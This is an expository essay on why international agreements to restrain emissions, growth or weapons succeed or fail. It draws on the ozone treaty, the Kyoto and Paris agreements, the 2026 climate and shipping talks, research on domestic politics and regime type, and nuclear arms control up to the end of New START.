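The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the treaty requires deep cuts, so it is the clearest exception to Barrett's rule.

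Ozone depletion was in some respects an unusually easy problem to solve. A thinner ozone layer would have harmed every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing CFCs cost little by comparison. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. Because the benefits were so much larger than the costs, the more developed countries had good reason to act even if some others did not.

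The treaty also gave countries a reason to join, because it bans members from trading CFCs, or products that contain them, with non-members. Barrett argues that this threat was credible because the ban protected members' own efforts from leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers, until each country wanted to join because the others had. Members never had to carry out the threat. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would not comply in time, hinting at trade restrictions was enough.

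Developing countries had to reach the same final limits as rich ones but got more time. From 1990, the treaty's Multilateral Fund also paid their costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. The cuts are permanent, so governments and firms could not wait for them to expire.

CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that the ozone treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

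### Kyoto and Paris

Governments hoped the Kyoto Protocol would be the first of several increasingly strict treaties. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it. Russia and other formerly communist countries were emitting far less than their limits allowed because their industries had collapsed. By 2005 Canada, which had promised a 6 percent cut, was emitting 25 percent more than in 1990.

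The Kyoto Protocol did have a penalty. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its next limit required its consent, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or refuse to take part. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving the protocol.

Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against it. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the next presidential election, and President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs. Europe could aim its retaliation at one country, whereas a country that punished Canada by emitting more carbon would have harmed everyone.

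The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Nearly every country belongs, but each decides what to pledge, and none is legally obliged to meet its pledge. Barrett calls the agreement self-enforcing because it is voluntary. In his experiments with Dannenberg on this kind of process, groups chose goals that were too weak, and players pledged less than the goals required and contributed less than they pledged.

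Harstad views Paris more favourably than Barrett does. By the 2010s, large emerging economies had become too important to leave out, and some of Kyoto's original members were no longer willing to accept strict limits. In his model, both changes favour a broad, shallow treaty. He and Barrett can both be right, since the best treaty governments will accept may still be much too weak. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without Paris, so it is hard to know how much the treaty has achieved.

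Even a voluntary treaty can lose members. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris.

### The climate talks of late 2026

COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political agreement, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

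Accounts differ on who was holding out. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, because many developing countries were willing to accept the draft despite its weakness on finance. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of countries that had blocked any mention of fossil fuels. Both accounts can be true, because under a consensus rule each side could block the other's text.

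The summit still produced some agreements. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists decisions on finance and climate adaptation, though Carbon Brief considers many of the results limited or procedural. Around 80 countries also signed a separate target for electricity to supply 35 percent of final energy use by 2035, which did not require other countries' consent. Countries did not reach consensus on how the talks make decisions, so they will discuss it again next year.

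Shipping, which produces about 3 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, was a better test of what treaties can do. In 2015, Barrett had recommended separate agreements for industries like this one. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, can adopt rules by vote, so no single state has a veto. Ports can also apply the rules to ships from countries that never accepted them, which makes free-riding difficult.

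In April 2025, IMO members voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft "net-zero framework". The framework would have required ships to use steadily cleaner fuel or pay, and the money would have helped developing countries reduce their shipping emissions. The United States then threatened the plan's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. In October 2025, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year.

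When they met again, they did not vote on it, and the talks ended on 4 December 2026 with only an outline for a new text, to be negotiated from April. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), most countries still backed the framework, including China, Brazil and the EU, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and other mainly oil-producing states opposed it. Under the outline, companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would probably be the last to benefit. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

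According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said no vote was held because forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. In other words, states that lost the vote could still obstruct the rules afterwards. The IMO did not require unanimous consent, but its leaders acted as though they needed something close to it. The American threats also show that powerful states can use economic penalties to prevent restraint as well as to enforce it.

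### What a limit on growth would lack

A treaty to limit total output would have few of the advantages of the ozone treaty. People who gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators because other chemicals did the same job, but output in general has no comparable substitute. CFC makers could also profit from selling replacements, whereas no large group of companies could expect to profit from everyone buying less.

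Trade restrictions would also be harder to use. Members of the ozone treaty could threaten to stop trading one group of chemicals and the products containing them. To pressure a country that was growing too fast, governments would have to restrict trade in nearly everything, at great cost to themselves. The country might also find other trading partners, particularly if many governments thought its growth was legitimate.

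Compensating countries for slower growth would cost far more than the ozone fund. India's economy produces roughly $4 trillion a year, so replacing the income lost from one percentage point less growth in a single year would cost about $40 billion every year afterwards. That is more than 17 times what the ozone fund had received in total by 2007. Poor countries would also question why they should give up growth in exchange for a yearly payment that a future donor government could cancel.

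A limit on one by-product or one dangerous technology could come much closer to the ozone case. It would be more likely to work if only a few companies could make the technology, if a safer substitute could do most of the same work, and if countries outside the treaty depended on its members for essential parts. Without a good substitute, the countries that would lose most have reason to fight the limit before it takes effect, as the oil producers did over shipping fuel.

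## Why governments depend on growth at home

The people who negotiate a treaty need support from a parliament, a ruling party, a finance ministry or an army, and these often want different things. A government may therefore refuse a restraint that would benefit its country, or promise one that it can't deliver. The models of treaties leave this out because they treat each country as one player with settled interests.

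### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with officials, party figures and interest groups at another. A country's "win-set" contains every agreement that would get enough support at home, and a deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose a rich country and a poor one have to divide the cost of cutting emissions, and each parliament would accept up to 60 percent of it. Both parliaments could pass any deal in which the rich country pays between 40 and 60 percent. If the rich country then starts to require a two-thirds majority for treaties, and this lowers its limit to 45 percent, only deals in which it pays between 40 and 45 percent can pass. Weak support at home has strengthened its bargaining position. But if the poor country's limit also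 falls to 45 percent, no deal can pass in both countries.

Putnam distinguishes a leader who breaks a promise to gain an advantage from one who wants to keep it but can't get it approved at home. He calls the second case involuntary defection. It can happen without democracy, since a leader may need the approval of generals. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

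He developed these ideas from a case in which governments bargained over growth. After the oil shock of the early 1970s, the United States and weaker economies wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies and help the others grow. The Germans and Japanese replied that careful managers shouldn't have to rescue spendthrifts, and the Germans complained about how much oil America imported. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the three governments exchanged promises.

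| | Main promise | Who wanted it at home | Who resisted it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **West Germany** | Extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output | Chancellor's Office, Economics Ministry, Social Democrats, trade unions | Finance Ministry, Free Democrats, business, the central bank |
| **Japan** | New efforts to reach 7 percent growth | Trade ministry, planning agency, some businesses and politicians | Finance Ministry |
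| **United States** | An end to price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980 | Senior economic officials | The president's political aides, opponents in Congress |

The governments carried out nearly everything they had promised. Putnam argues that the supporters in each country were too weak to win alone, and that foreign pressure would have failed without them. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public but "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. American negotiators sometimes invited foreigners to press them harder about oil.

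The American promise to lift oil price controls came closest to restraint, because higher prices would discourage consumption. Germany and Japan had kept their promises more than six months before President Carter decided to lift the controls, so he could have benefited without keeping his own. He kept it anyway, partly because breaking it would have been damaging, but he phased in the change so that American prices would reach world levels only in October 1981, after the next election.

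An international deal can thus help a domestic minority get the policy it wants, but the minority has to exist already. Security officials who fear a dangerous technology might form such a minority in several governments at once. It is hard, however, to name a powerful ministry in any large country that wants lower total output.

### The G20's promise to grow faster

In Brisbane, the leaders of the G20 (2014), a forum of 19 large economies and the European Union, agreed to make their combined GDP at least 2 percent higher by 2018 than forecasters had expected in October 2013. Members offered more than 1,000 reforms, and the IMF and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculated that carrying them all out would add 2.1 percent, or more than $2 trillion.

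G20 members were slow to carry out their growth strategies. *Quantifying the Implementation of G-20 Members' Growth Strategies* (IMF, OECD and World Bank, 2015) found that they had fully carried out just under half of their key commitments. A year later, the G20 (2016) put the share at 55 percent and reported that the completed reforms whose effects economists could estimate would add 1 percent to GDP by 2018. At about the halfway point, the Lowy Institute's *Why the G20's growth pledges have foundered* said the commitment "looks like a dud".

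In 2018, the G20's *Buenos Aires Action Plan* said members had achieved "more than half" of the goal and would reach the rest late. That claim refers to the estimated effect of policies, so the G20 could have met its target even if the world economy had grown more slowly than forecasters expected in 2013.

Free-riding explains little of this failure, since a country that reforms its own labour market or builds better railways keeps most of the benefit. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia's G20 plans died in Buenos Aires* attributes the failure to domestic politics. Australia had championed the goal but mostly listed policies it already had, and such reforms need domestic leadership more than international coordination. At Bonn, each leader could tell opponents that a concession had secured something from another country. The G20's members had asked little of each other, so they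 had less to show for an unpopular reform.

Both agreements aimed to increase growth, which nearly every government wants. An agreement to restrain growth would face the same domestic opposition and would also give each country a reason to leave the sacrifice to others.

### What growth does for an elected government

Voters tend to reward growth. The economist Ray Fair estimates that each extra percentage point of growth in output per person during the first nine months of an American election year adds roughly two thirds of a point to the governing party's vote share. But the American economy grew by nearly 3 percent in 2024 and the governing party still lost, with many voters angry about prices. And Japan's Liberal Democrats have governed through most of three decades of slow growth.

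According to Albert, states also depend on growth because governments need tax revenue for welfare and infrastructure, people need new jobs when machines replace old ones, and borrowers need income to repay their debts.

If output per hour rises by 1.5 percent a year and total output stays the same, after ten years the economy needs 14 percent fewer hours of work. Either the average working week falls from 40 hours to about 34½, or roughly one job in seven disappears.

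Slower growth also makes public debt harder to sustain. Suppose a government owes the equivalent of a year's GDP and pays 3 percent interest. If GDP, including inflation, grows by 4 percent a year, the government can spend, excluding interest payments, about 1 percent of GDP more than it raises in taxes without the debt rising relative to GDP. If growth falls to 2 percent, it has to raise about 1 percent of GDP more than it spends. That is a difference of about 2 percent of GDP every year, though it would be smaller if interest rates also fell, as they did in Japan.

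Pensions raise a similar problem where today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Suppose the pension is half the average wage. With three workers for each pensioner, every worker pays a sixth of her wage. If ageing reduces this to two workers per pensioner over 25 years, each pays a quarter. If wages rise by 1.5 percent a year over that period, workers still take home about 31 percent more at the end of it, and pensions rise too. Without growth, workers' take-home pay falls by 10 percent.

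A government could deal with all of this by shortening the working week, taxing wealth or cutting pensions. But each takes away something people already have, and they will resist.

Pettifor (2024), in *Global Economic Governance*, points out that governments haven't always pursued continuous growth. The economists who developed national accounts in the 1930s and 1940s wanted full employment and had no plan for output to rise every year. In November 1961, when British unemployment was only 1.2 percent, the OECD agreed on a target of 50 percent growth over the decade. Pettifor blames such targets for the inflation of the 1970s and the financial crises that followed, though many economists would give more weight to oil prices and monetary policy. Her history is better evidence that governments chose growth as a goal than that they could easily abandon it now, after decades of making pension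 promises that depend on it.

### What growth does for an autocracy

Leaders who don't face competitive elections still have to keep the public and their own officials reasonably content. When people accept a government because of what it delivers, political scientists call this "performance legitimacy." China's Communist Party is the usual example. The Chinese government sets a national growth target in most years. It aimed for about 5 percent in both 2023 and 2024 and reported meeting the target both times.

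These targets also affect officials' careers. Provinces and cities set their own, often above the national one, because their leaders compete for promotion. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that the party had been more likely to promote provincial leaders whose economies grew quickly and to remove those whose economies did badly. But Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found in 2012 that growth did little to raise the rank of the party's Central Committee members, for whom connections mattered more. Growth may therefore matter most in the lower ranks. In 2013 the party told its personnel departments to stop judging officials by GDP alone. In 2017 the province of Liaoning admitted that it had inflated its economic figures for years.

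China's leaders can sometimes impose restraint that elected politicians would avoid. In 2020, they restricted borrowing by property developers, although property was one of the country's main sources of growth. After the housing market slumped, they loosened the restrictions. An autocrat also bargains at a domestic table, even if fewer people sit at it. (Whether such a government keeps its treaty promises is a separate matter.)

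### Planned reduction in rich countries

Degrowth economists accept that modern states depend on growth and want to remove the dependence. Jason Hickel and others distinguish degrowth from a recession, in which an economy that depends on growth stops growing and people lose their jobs. Under degrowth, a government would deliberately cut production of some things, such as private jets, large cars and appliances designed to wear out, and expand others, such as healthcare and public transport. A shorter working week would share out the remaining work, and free basic services would let people live well on less income. Because rich countries use far more energy and materials per person, they would go first, leaving poorer countries room to grow.

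Albert describes a version that draws on the economist Steffen Lange and includes strict caps on material use, minimum and maximum incomes, more worker-owned cooperatives, and controls on money creation to prevent excessive debt. Some of this would work in theory. In the earlier example, workers whose week fell to 34½ hours could keep the same weekly pay because each hour would produce 16 percent more. Pensions are harder, since an ageing country without growth still has to cut somebody's income.

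The economist Alessio Terzi argued in Project Syndicate in March 2024 that the political obstacles to degrowth are insurmountable. He thinks its supporters see partial reforms, such as shorter hours or bans on highly polluting activities, as defending a system they want to abolish. They also rely on a moral awakening, he says, although the major religions have preached simple living for centuries without reducing consumption much. And they expect countries with shrinking economies to send more money abroad, when having fewer resources makes countries less generous. Growing economies were already struggling to fund compensation for climate damage in poor countries. Terzi would rather redirect growth with renewable energy, new technology and more recycling.

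Terzi's first charge is too sweeping. Albert, writing a month earlier, criticised Marxists for ignoring near-term reforms and thought a post-growth economy could keep profits, markets, private property and wage labour. He thinks social movements and regulation could force business owners to accept lower profits, and doesn't expect them to become enlightened by themselves. But he believes ordinary people would need a very different idea of the good life, so Terzi's doubts about moral change still apply to part of Albert's plan.

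The point about generosity is stronger. In 2025, Britain decided to cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income to pay for defence, even while its economy was still growing, if slowly. Supporters of degrowth can fairly answer that Terzi's alternative also meets resistance, since he describes a backlash against today's much milder climate policies. Political difficulty counts against both plans, though probably more against the one that asks people to accept lower incomes.

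Degrowth in one country would also run into the problem of separate governments. Albert expects that, under current conditions, income caps and low profits would lead investors to move their money abroad, and suggests coordinated controls on capital. A country would have good reason to stay out of such an arrangement, because it would then attract the money that left the others.

### Free-riding or conflict at home?

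The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that domestic conflict explains climate politics better than free-riding does. Suppose closing a country's coal mines would cost 100,000 miners and mine owners $30 billion and give 50 million other citizens $50 billion in benefits. The country would gain $20 billion by acting alone, so it needs no treaty. But each miner or owner would lose $300,000, while each of the other citizens would gain only $1,000, so the miners and owners will fight much harder. If they keep the mines open, other countries will see a free-rider, although the government may have given little thought to what those countries were doing.

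Aklin and Mildenberger say the evidence supports neither of the free-riding account's predictions, which are that governments will match their policies to what others do and that they will do nothing without an agreement that limits free-riding. Finland and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before the UN climate convention existed. The European Union kept its Kyoto commitments after the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, and started a carbon market in 2005.

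However, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. This looks like a demand for reciprocity, but senators who mainly wanted to protect industries in their own states could also have used reciprocity as a respectable argument. The vote can't show which motive mattered more.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, defend the free-riding account. Its defenders need not accept the two predictions. In the ten-country model, governments free-ride but still provide some restraint without an agreement, and none of them matches the others. If extra restraint became less useful as the total rose, a government would do less when others did more, the opposite of matching. The account predicts too little restraint rather than none, so Sweden's carbon tax doesn't refute it.

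Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that free-riding lacks empirical support. They have a point, because a theory compatible with both action and inaction is hard to test. But free-riding could also be present and hard to see. For example, one country's success with wind power may encourage others to copy it, which would hide any tendency to do less because others are doing more.

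Both explanations can be true of the same country. Suppose closing the mines costs miners and owners $30 billion but brings the other citizens only $20 billion, because most of the benefit goes abroad. The country then loses $10 billion by acting alone. If other countries also closed their mines under a treaty, the other citizens might gain another $40 billion, for a national gain of $30 billion. The treaty would solve the free-rider problem, but the miners and owners would still lose $30 billion and resist, so someone would have to compensate or outvote them. Germany chose compensation in 2020, when it promised its coal regions up to €40 billion as part of a law to end the use of coal.

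If Bilal and Känzig are right that deep emissions cuts would pay for themselves, domestic conflict could also explain why the United States has cut so little. It explains less well why countries don't pay for benefits that go almost entirely to foreigners, since even a united public would have little selfish reason to pay for them.

Foreign promises can affect domestic opinion too. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries on how people respond to other countries' climate pledges. Only unconditional pledges raised support for more ambitious policy. Diplomats often prefer to make their pledges conditional on other countries' action, because this protects them from free-riders, but conditional pledges may do less to win public support abroad.

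### What ordinary people say they would give up

Leaders may also underestimate what their citizens would accept. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. These countries contain 92 percent of the world's population and produce 96 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions. Sixty-nine percent said yes, and another 6 percent said they would give less. Willingness was lower in the richest fifth of countries (62 percent) than in the poorest fifth (78 percent). Eighty-nine percent of all respondents wanted their government to do more.

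The interviewers also asked people to guess what share of their fellow citizens would give 1 percent. The average guess was 43 percent, while the true figure was 69, and the average was too low in all 125 countries. This matters because many people will contribute only if they expect others to. Someone whose guess was 10 points higher was about 4.6 points more likely to be willing to give. If correcting the guesses had the same effect, willingness would rise by about 12 points. The real effect is probably smaller, since people who are willing to give may assume that others are too.

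Telling an interviewer that you would give money also doesn't commit you to giving it. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1 percent donated 43 percent more to a climate charity than those who wouldn't, so the answers do predict behavior to some extent. But in June 2021, nearly 52 percent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and air tickets. People may want climate action and still oppose a particular law that makes them pay for it.

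In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied sacrifices that help only people who come later. Each group of five players represented a generation, and the first group started with a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20 units. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

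When players decided individually, 68 percent took no more than a fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation were still full, and none was full by the fourth. One player who takes 20 can ruin a pool for four who take 10 each. In another 20 games, all five players proposed an amount and everyone received the median. All 20 pools lasted to the end.

Voting helped partly because a majority could overrule greedy players. If each player independently has a 68 percent chance of being moderate, all five will be moderate only about 15 percent of the time, but at least three will be moderate about 81 percent of the time. Voting also raised the share of moderate players to 88 percent, probably because players no longer had to fear that others would waste their sacrifice.

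*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the experiment with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Some groups knew the limit, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50.

| | Groups that refilled the pool when they knew the limit | Groups that refilled the pool when they didn't know it exactly |
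|---|---|---|
| **Individual decisions** | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| **Median vote** | 87.5% | 84.6% |

When the threshold is uncertain, a binding vote seems to provide much of the assurance that the voluntary pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments lacked.

The players had small sums at stake, at most a dollar each in the later experiment, and restraint cost everyone in a group the same amount. A miner who would lose her job has much more reason to vote against restraint than a neighbour who would pay 1 percent of his income. A laboratory vote also takes effect at once, with no parliament or ministry to weaken it.

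Hauser and colleagues also tested a vote that bound only three of the five players and left the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 percent of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5 percent did when it bound three. A national election can bind everyone in one country, but it leaves the people of about 189 other countries free to use the shared atmosphere as they like.

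## Agreements between democracies and autocracies

Almost any serious restraint of emissions or of a dangerous technology would need China, Russia or both to take part. China holds no national elections, and Russia's elections don't put its leader at risk. The restraint would therefore have to hold between autocracies like these and democracies, where voters can remove their leaders and settle their country's policy on growth.

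### Do democracies cooperate more?

In 2009 Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared how 185 countries dealt with climate change between 1990 and 2004. More democratic countries made stronger political commitments, for instance by ratifying treaties, but democracy had no clear effect on the level or trend of emissions. This isn't surprising, since a country can ratify a treaty much faster than it can replace power stations and cars that last for decades. The data end before 2008, when the Kyoto Protocol's emissions limits began to apply, so they can't show whether democracies kept to those limits.

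Marina Povitkina studied emissions in 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries emitted less carbon dioxide than autocracies only where corruption was low.

In 1999, Brett Ashley Leeds found that in data on Cold War events, two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more than a democracy and an autocracy did. She argued that elected leaders find it harder than autocrats to back out of a deal, and harder to adjust if their partner backs out. By her account, two democracies can rely on each other and two autocracies can cope if a partner backs out, but a democracy that deals with an autocracy takes a larger risk than its partner does.

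Autocracies also differ in how much they cooperate. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found in 2014, using events from 1990 to 2004, that single-party states cooperated more than states run by the military or by one dominant leader. They attribute this to features that single-party states share to some extent with democracies, such as accountable leaders and policies that are harder to change on a whim.

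Most events in such data, like official visits and statements of support, require little sacrifice. Governments of the same type also tend to share allies and enemies, and the effect of this is hard to separate from the effect of their institutions. So this research gives some reason to expect trouble between governments of different types, but it provides little evidence about a deal in which each gives up growth.

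### Who pays for breaking a promise?

James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer political damage at home, which he called an audience cost. A threat is easier to believe when abandoning it would hurt the leader in this way. Fearon suggested that democracies can make believable threats more easily, because voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them.

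He was writing about military crises, but the reasoning also applies to treaties. In the pollution game, a penalty of more than 1 unit for growing makes restraint the better choice, and angry voters can impose that penalty without an international enforcer. But a leader who would lose 1.5 units by breaking an unconditional promise does better to keep it even if the other country cheats, because she gets −1 by keeping her word and −1.5 by breaking it. She should therefore promise restraint only on condition that the other country also practises it, and she will need a way to find out whether it does.

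Michael Tomz tested whether audience costs exist by asking American adults about an imaginary president who let one country invade another. Disapproval was about 16 points higher if the president had first threatened to stop the invasion. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied that real leaders rarely make threats clear enough for this to matter, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said earlier.

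Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats, like democratic leaders, can be punished at home for backing down from a threat. Senior party members or generals can remove a leader if they can act together and disapprove of his backing down. This risk makes his threats more believable only if foreigners can see it. The Soviet leadership met these conditions when it removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, partly over his conduct in the Cuban missile crisis. Weeks found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in getting others to take their threats seriously. The exceptions were mainly regimes where one man controlled the careers, and perhaps the lives, of anyone who might punish him.

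Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser later pointed out that most disputes in the standard data contained no explicit threat. Using better data, they too found no democratic advantage. Fearon's mechanism is probably real, but democracy is a poor predictor of whether a country will keep its word.

China is also hard to classify now. It is a single-party state, which on Weeks's account should make its promises more credible. But the party abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi Jinping has since filled the top posts with his allies, so foreigners find it harder to identify anyone who could punish him for breaking a promise.

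### When elections undo a promise

Voters can punish a leader who breaks a promise, but they can also elect someone who campaigned on breaking it. If each American presidential election had a 25 percent chance of bringing in a government that abandons a particular agreement, the agreement would have a 0.75^5, or about 24 percent, chance of surviving five elections. At that rate, a 20-year plan to restrain growth would probably not last, even if all the presidents kept their own promises.

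The American record makes this a reasonable worry. President Obama concluded a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump left it in 2018. Senate approval makes an agreement only slightly harder to undo. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles by 88 votes to 2, and thirty years later President George W. Bush withdrew from it on his own authority, after six months' notice. The United States has also entered and left the Paris Agreement twice.

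Autocracies can also go back on their commitments. In a study of military alliances, Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies were more likely to break their commitments after a new leader came to power with a different group of supporters, while democracies were not. However, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch had earlier found democracies less likely to come to an ally's aid in war. Alliances usually serve interests that both major political parties at home accept, whereas the parties in the United States disagree sharply about climate policy, so Leeds, Mattes and Vogel's finding about democracies may not apply to agreements to restrain growth.

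### The trouble with thorough inspection

If promises alone are weak, each side will want to check on the other. An arms race costs both rivals a great deal and often leaves neither ahead, yet rivals seldom agree to limit weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is because inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal where a country is weak and what to attack.

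Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to each country, compared with an arms race. Cheating without being caught is worth 10, and a cheat who is caught gets 0 because the race resumes. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, a country prefers to comply when

4 > (1 − *d*) × 10,

so inspectors must catch more than 60 percent of cheating. Now suppose the information they gather costs the inspected country 5*d* in lost security. At 60 percent this is 3, which leaves each country a net gain of 1. If secrets are more valuable and the cost is 8*d*, inspection at that level costs 4.8 and the agreement isn't worth having. Both countries might sincerely want to stop the race and still find no level of inspection that works.

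Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through the efforts to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, the interwar rivalries, and the Cold War. They estimate that these contests account for nearly 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Their explanation holds even if both sides are rational and neither is aggressive, which makes it more troubling than the usual explanation, a lack of political will.

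Regime type affects how much a state gives up by accepting inspection. A foreign visitor could learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, so inspectors would reveal relatively little more. The Soviet Union kept much more secret, so it had more to lose from inspection. The secrecy that gives an autocracy more to lose also makes inspection more necessary to the other side.

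### Checking growth when the government keeps the accounts

A limit on output would need a reliable measure of it. Luis Martínez compared reported GDP with the light that satellites record at night, for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. He concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. For example, an autocracy that grew by 4 percent would report about 5.4 percent.

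Night lights are only a rough measure of growth, and an economy that shifts from factories to services may grow without getting much brighter. But Martínez allowed for differences in economic structure and several other factors. He also found that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate and that it appeared in the parts of GDP that depend most on official information, which would be hard to explain by lighting habits.

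Over 20 years, exaggeration on this scale would make an economy look about 31 percent larger than it was. If a treaty then froze each country's GDP at its reported level, the exaggerating country could expand its real output by 31 percent while its official figures stayed flat, which would take nearly seven years at 4 percent growth. The cap would also give a government that used to inflate its figures a reason to hide growth instead. Martínez's estimate is therefore better evidence that such governments can manipulate their figures than of whether they would overstate or understate them under a treaty.

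Outsiders could check a limit on steel plants or coal power much more easily, since satellites can see them.

### From the test ban to the end of New START

Nuclear arms control is the best test of whether such opposed governments can jointly restrain themselves, because the United States and the Soviet Union did so repeatedly while each was preparing to destroy the other. Inspections were an obstacle in the early talks. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a ban on tests everywhere except underground, which each could monitor without inspections on the other's territory.

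In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. The Soviet Union first accepted regular visits by American inspectors in 1987, under the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

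The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design. This worked as a practical answer to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because covered warheads are still easy to count.

The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Treaties explain only part of the decline, since the Cold War also ended and neither side needed so many warheads. But the history shows that a democracy and an autocracy can make deep, verified cuts.

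Agreements between democracies and autocracies can fail through secret cheating or open withdrawal. The Soviet Union joined a 1972 ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, and secretly expanded its programme. It also violated the missile defence treaty by building a radar that American satellites found in 1983. The United States has more often left treaties openly, as it did with the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile. Russia has also left agreements openly. Inspections can help against cheating, but they can't stop a government from withdrawing.

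Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Lewis and Stein (2022), in *New New START or New Finish?*, discussed restarting them and asked how anyone could inspect bases during the war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that this left Russia and the United States without a limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades, and mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

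Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits for a year if the United States did the same. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026). A Russian diplomat quoted in *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) blamed the United States and said Washington was ready to put extra warheads back on existing missiles, although it hadn't announced an increase. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

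The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But they set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They gave no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

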